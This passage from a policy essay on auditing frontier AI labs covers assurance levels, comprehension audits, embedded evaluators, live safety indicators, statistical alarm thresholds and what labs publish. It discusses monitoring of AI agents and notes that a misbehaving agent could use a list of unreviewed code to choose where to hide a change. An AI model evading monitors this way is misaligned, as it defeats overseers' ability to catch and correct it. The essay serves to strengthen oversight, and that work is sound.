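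Anthropic's public wording was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.3, so a reader who saw only that wording could not tell how close the company was to a doubling. The difference also affects how worried outsiders should be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

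### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a light check from a thorough one. The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if a lab tried to deceive its auditors. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate labs, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing.

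| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
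| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor could check a coverage figure at several levels. At the first, the auditor might recalculate it from a log extract prepared by the lab. At the second, the auditor would draw the sample and interview the engineers who wrote the query. *Comprehension Audits* describes engagements at this level and above as lasting at least several months. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the lab had fabricated a convincing set of logs.

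METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came closer to the second level than most earlier work, because METR's staff saw internal data and questioned employees. But they studied only the pace of research, not the company's risks as a whole. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

### Checking what staff understand

An auditor can trace a figure to the logs and still find that nobody at the lab can explain how the system that produced it works. AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, which may include the code that calculates their metrics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes an Anthropic employee as saying "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

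In the audits the paper proposes, staff explain a piece of work without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis orally. Independent auditors follow a lab's research and choose a "contribution", such as an experiment or a change to how the lab trains a model. They grade the team as a whole, so no one person has to know everything. The team needs a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process that produced the work, but only good familiarity with the findings. Staff don't have to explain model behaviour that the field doesn't understand.

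A team that fails must stop developing the contribution, and hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI both have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but an auditor can award one without asking whether engineers understand their own systems.

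Comprehension audits are still a proposal. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. This suggests that expecting an audit might improve understanding. Auditors would have to give little warning, though, because an engineer with a week's notice could learn to explain a component that nobody had understood when it went into use.

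An auditor could ask the team responsible for a live metric which runs the query excludes, what happens when the monitor crashes, and what would make the figure wrong. If the team had to ask an AI model for the answers, the figure would deserve less trust, even if the arithmetic were correct.

### Evaluators inside the lab

A live metric can go wrong on any day, including after a visiting auditor's few weeks at the lab are over. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space, and it cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

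Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Permanent access is much better than letting evaluators see only what the lab has written for them, because they could recalculate a coverage figure on any day. But the November assessment showed that a lab without a veto can still withhold most of the important evidence.

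Other labs will also bring in outsiders if they keep their promise under the White House accord, which commits each signatory to hire an external auditor by 31 December. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor checks whether a particular claim or figure is correct, while an evaluator judges how dangerous a system is. A lab could therefore meet the pledge as Anthropic describes it by hiring an evaluator who never looks at its logs.

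### Objections to outside checks

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the missing material would make METR's findings harder for outsiders to verify, but said that publishing it could hurt the company commercially and help its rivals speed up. That is a reasonable argument for hiding estimates of algorithmic progress, especially for people worried about the speed of AI development. But it is a weak reason to hide the share of agent activity that a monitor reads, because that figure would not help a competitor train a better model. An auditor could confirm the share publicly while keeping the logs private.

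For the most sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see them, on the lab's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that are too sensitive to share, though the auditors would have to check the summaries. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants Congress to see METR's full report and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

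Every outsider with access to a lab's data gives attackers another possible way to steal it. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried but failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Labs can reduce the risk by having auditors work on the lab's own machines with read-only access, so that no logs leave the lab.

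The cost of an outside assessment is modest by the standards of a frontier lab. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, plus Anthropic staff time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so donors can fund a good deal of this work. It is less certain that they would keep paying for routine checks of a dozen labs.

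Dependence on the labs is harder to fix. METR needs their cooperation to do its work, and it admits that this influenced the design of its pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. Bot Mutiny notes METR's concern that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. METR also couldn't insist on the check of safety computing that Anthropic dropped partway through the November assessment, though it could tell readers that the check had been dropped.

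A law could set what auditors may see and when a company may redact, instead of leaving these choices to the labs. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors, and standard terms that stop labs from shopping around for a friendly auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditations. In the Gujarat trial, researchers assigned auditors at random and a central fund paid them. The trial supports going further and taking the choice of auditor away from the lab.

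There may also be too few people qualified to check the numbers, especially when labs recruit from the same small group. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict. From 2028, Illinois will need auditors for every large developer, and the accord's deadline is much sooner.

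The shortage is worst for work that requires judgement, such as deciding whether an alignment test would detect a model that hides its motives. Checking a coverage figure is closer to ordinary financial auditing. A data analyst who had never trained an AI model could draw 300 runs from a lab's job list and count how many the monitor had read.

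## Tying measurements to claims and to action

An auditor may confirm that monitors read 97% of a lab's agent runs, but the lab may never have said whether 97% is enough. A lab can settle this in advance by attaching a metric, a threshold and a response to a claim. For example, it might claim that agents can't change training code without a person noticing. The metric would be the share of changes that a person reviews, and the lab would state what it will do if that share falls below 95%. The claim and the stated response are attestations, and outsiders can use the metric to see when the response is due.

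### Safety cases that a number can reopen

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case for a finished design and revisited it when the design changed or its certificate came up for renewal. AI models change too often for that. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes these as safety cases in which developers link claims to live metrics called safety performance indicators and use partly automated software to help revise the argument as the system changes.

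UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, already includes safety performance indicators. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that each indicator compares a metric with a threshold and belongs to one claim in the safety case. A breach counts as evidence that the claim is false, so engineers must find the cause and respond. They might correct the argument, update the software or restrict the cars, for example by lowering their speed or grounding the fleet. A lab could similarly stop agents from editing training code until it knew why reviews had fallen.

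A claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine, for instance if reviewers approve changes without reading them. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that check the other indicators. One raises an alarm when the system causes a loss but no lower-level indicator has breached its threshold. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack could have set off this alarm, because coverage of coding traffic could have stayed at 99.9% throughout. The lab would then need a new indicator for the activity it had missed.

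*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a way to find gaps between a safety argument and its measurements before an accident reveals them. Every indicator should be justified in the argument, and there should be an indicator for every quantity the argument uses. This check would expose a safety case that relied on an 80% catch rate nobody was still measuring.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a looser version of the same idea. Developers must list the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update their report to the AI Office within "a reasonable amount of time". For models used internally, Delaney and colleagues suggest 14 days.

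Those deadlines apply only to writing the new argument, so agents could keep working for two weeks under a safety case that the lab knew had failed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that automated vehicles should never operate under an invalid argument. A lab could meet that standard by restricting the agents immediately and rewriting the safety case afterwards.

### Pairing a risk with a control

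A threshold of 95% needs a justification. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes deriving thresholds from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Key risk indicators measure something that makes harm more likely, usually what the model can do, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work.

In one fictional example, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the lab must maintain level 3 on a published scale of security for model weights. This is meant to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the lab can't reach that level, it must pause development.

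Any two of these quantities determine the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 4% chance a year of causing that much damage. To get below 1%, the safeguards must remove more than three-quarters of the risk. If the next model's chance without safeguards is 10%, they must remove more than nine-tenths, so the first model's safeguards may not be enough.

A fixed code review rate also leaves more changes unreviewed as the number of changes grows. If agents make 5,000 changes to training code a week, a 95% review rate leaves 250 unreviewed. At 20,000 changes a week, it leaves 1,000, and the lab would have to review 98.75% to get back to 250.

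The hardest part is estimating the 4%. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to link a model's abilities to a quantity of harm with current methods. They suggest structured surveys of experts, who might say which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. The answers would still be judgements, but critics could dispute a written estimate more easily than the word "acceptable".

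### Telling a bad week from bad luck

Suppose a lab claims that people review 95% of changes to its training code. Approval records don't show whether anyone read a change, so an assessor examines 1,000 random changes a week for signs of real review. Even if the true rate is exactly 95%, the weekly figure will vary by chance. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

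A week at 94% may therefore be noise, since about 9% of weeks will come out at 94% or lower if the true rate is 95%. A week below about 93.6%, two standard errors under the claim, should prompt an inquiry. Factories use the same method to track faulty products. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, a guide to statistical software, describes charts whose limits are a chosen number of standard errors from the expected share.

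The lab has to choose between more false alarms and slower detection:

| Investigate below | False alarms if the true rate is 95% | Average wait for an alarm if the rate falls to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 93.6% (two standard errors) | About one a year | About 4 weeks |
| 92.9% (three standard errors) | About one every 12 years | About 15 weeks |

One false alarm a year from a single indicator is tolerable, but a lab with 20 such indicators would have about 22 a year. Staff who investigate an alarm every two or three weeks and find nothing may start dismissing alarms, as reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some warnings about faulty training environments. With the lower limit, 20 indicators would produce one or two false alarms a year.

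Slow drift is harder to notice. If the true rate falls by a tenth of a point each week, it reaches 94% after ten weeks without any single week looking unusual. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends a running total for detecting small or gradual shifts. Each week, the lab could subtract that week's percentage from 94.5 and add the result to the total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A week at 94% adds 0.5, and a week at 95% subtracts 0.5. If the lab investigates when the total passes 2.5, false alarms are about as rare as with the 92.9% limit, but the lab would notice a lasting fall to 94% in about six weeks on average, instead of 15.

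These calculations account only for chance in the sample. The true rate may also vary, for example when reviewers are on holiday, so the lab should check how much it varied in past weeks before setting the limits. The lab should also aim for a higher rate than it promises, because with a true rate of 97% it would almost never fall below either limit by chance. The EU's code similarly requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

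### Who may override an alarm

Someone has to decide whether an alarm is false, and the manager whose project would stop has a reason to say it is. Campos and colleagues want to separate the roles. Senior managers own particular risks and make the decisions, a chief risk officer challenges them without owning any risks, a board committee oversees both, and auditors test whether the arrangement works.

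Few labs have promised anything like this. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks, the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit. They also found it unclear who makes the final decision on steps such as pausing development, or who can veto them.

A sensible rule would make it easier to pause an activity than to restart it. Anyone on duty could pause it after an alarm, but only a named executive outside the project could restart it before the inquiry ended. The executive would have to give a written reason, and the permission would expire after a few days. On 27 June, such a rule would have required someone senior at OpenAI to explain in writing why the cybersecurity test should continue.

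The lab could also publish how many alarms its managers overrode. If they overrode ten out of twelve, either the threshold is badly set or the managers are ignoring it, and an auditor could find out which. For the most serious breaches, the lab could rule out overrides, much as prompt corrective action rules limit bank supervisors' discretion once a bank's capital falls too far.

### Public, regulator or auditor

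The same review rate is useful to different people for different reasons.

| Audience | What it could receive | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Overall rate, worst week, thresholds and breaches | Hold the lab to its claim, and put pressure on it | Any way to check the rate |
| Regulator | Rates for each system, and the results of inquiries | Compare labs, and use its legal powers | Its own view of what the lab runs |
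| Auditor | The code changes, logs and sampling method | Check whether the rate is correct | Power to make the lab act |

A lab's own staff can read the figures it publishes and may recognise a false one. Outsiders can also roughly check a few figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent researchers use public sources to estimate how a lab divides its computing power and how many researchers it has.

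A regulator can do more about a breach than the public can, but it may not know what is missing from a report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that products sold to the public leave signs that outsiders can observe, while internal systems don't. Regulators therefore can't reliably find out on their own which internal systems exist or what they do. They need auditors to find this out, but auditors can't compel a lab to fix anything, so enforcement has to come from regulators.

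Regulators could also compare labs more easily if the labs measured the same things. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes that companies commit to a standard set of metrics for early signs of dangerous capabilities, then build their safety cases on the results.

Charnock and colleagues propose public reports in which each lab would, for now, decide which details are too sensitive to include. That makes it easy to withhold an embarrassing figure, so a regulator should set a minimum that every lab must publish. Industry-wide figures would protect secrets better, but they can hide the lab with the worst results. If five labs review 98% of changes and a sixth reviews 60%, the average is still about 92%.

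### What publication can give away

Publishing safety figures can help attackers, some figures much more than others. Charnock and colleagues note that descriptions of how a lab trains a model to behave well generally reveal no specific weakness, while details of its monitors might. Delaney and colleagues would put information about protection against malicious employees in a confidential annex, for the same reason that companies rarely publish the results of attacks they commission on their own systems. A lab could also publish its weekly figures a month late, so that outsiders could still see a bad week but a thief couldn't use the figures to time a theft.

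Monitored models may also read these reports, so Delaney and colleagues advise labs to consider, when deciding what to redact, that a misbehaving AI system might obtain one. Labs can keep a report out of training data more easily than they can keep it from a person, but an agent with internet access could look it up. The agent would learn little from an overall review rate of 95%, but it could use a list of the code that nobody reviews to choose where to hide a change, so only the auditor should receive that list.

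Letting competitors see a lab's figures is a concern mainly when the figures are about resources. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a lab reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, rivals may speed up their own automated research. They suggest publishing a less detailed summary, or giving the figure only to regulators and evaluators.

A duty to publish also gives a lab an incentive to stop looking for problems, and confidential reporting only partly removes that incentive. A better remedy is to require a minimum amount of searching. If the assessor examines fewer than 1,000 changes in a week, that counts as a breach, whatever the review rate.

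The wording of the promise also matters. In California, a lab that wrote "we will never review less than 95% of changes" into its framework could face a fine for an ordinary lapse, so its lawyers would probably delete the number. If the lab instead promised to investigate and report every week in which it reviewed less than 93.6% of changes, a low week would not break the promise, but failing to report it would.

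### Fixed thresholds in a fast-moving field

Many people in the field doubt, with good reason, that anyone can choose the right numbers yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes thresholds for AI as often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. Thresholds also go out of date, because once models reach the top of a test, a threshold on it can't separate a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one. A lab that tied its safeguards to the score might keep meeting its own rule while the risk grew. Stelling and colleagues criticise the frameworks' vagueness but accept that some discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

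Metrics without thresholds, such as the figures Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026, don't bind anyone. Some labs' frameworks judge risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. An explicit limit, even a poorly chosen one, gives outsiders a fixed reference point for detecting such a decline.

Flexibility is a stronger argument against thresholds that nobody can change, or that automatically halt a project, than against thresholds that trigger an inquiry. An unnecessary inquiry takes a few days of staff time, so a lab can start with a rough number and improve it. It could have each threshold expire after, say, six months, so that someone has to reconsider it. The EU's code already requires developers to log how and why they change their frameworks, and a lab could do the same for its thresholds. It could tighten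 a threshold immediately but loosen one only after publishing its reasons and waiting 30 days, which would prevent managers from loosening a threshold in the week the lab was about to breach it.
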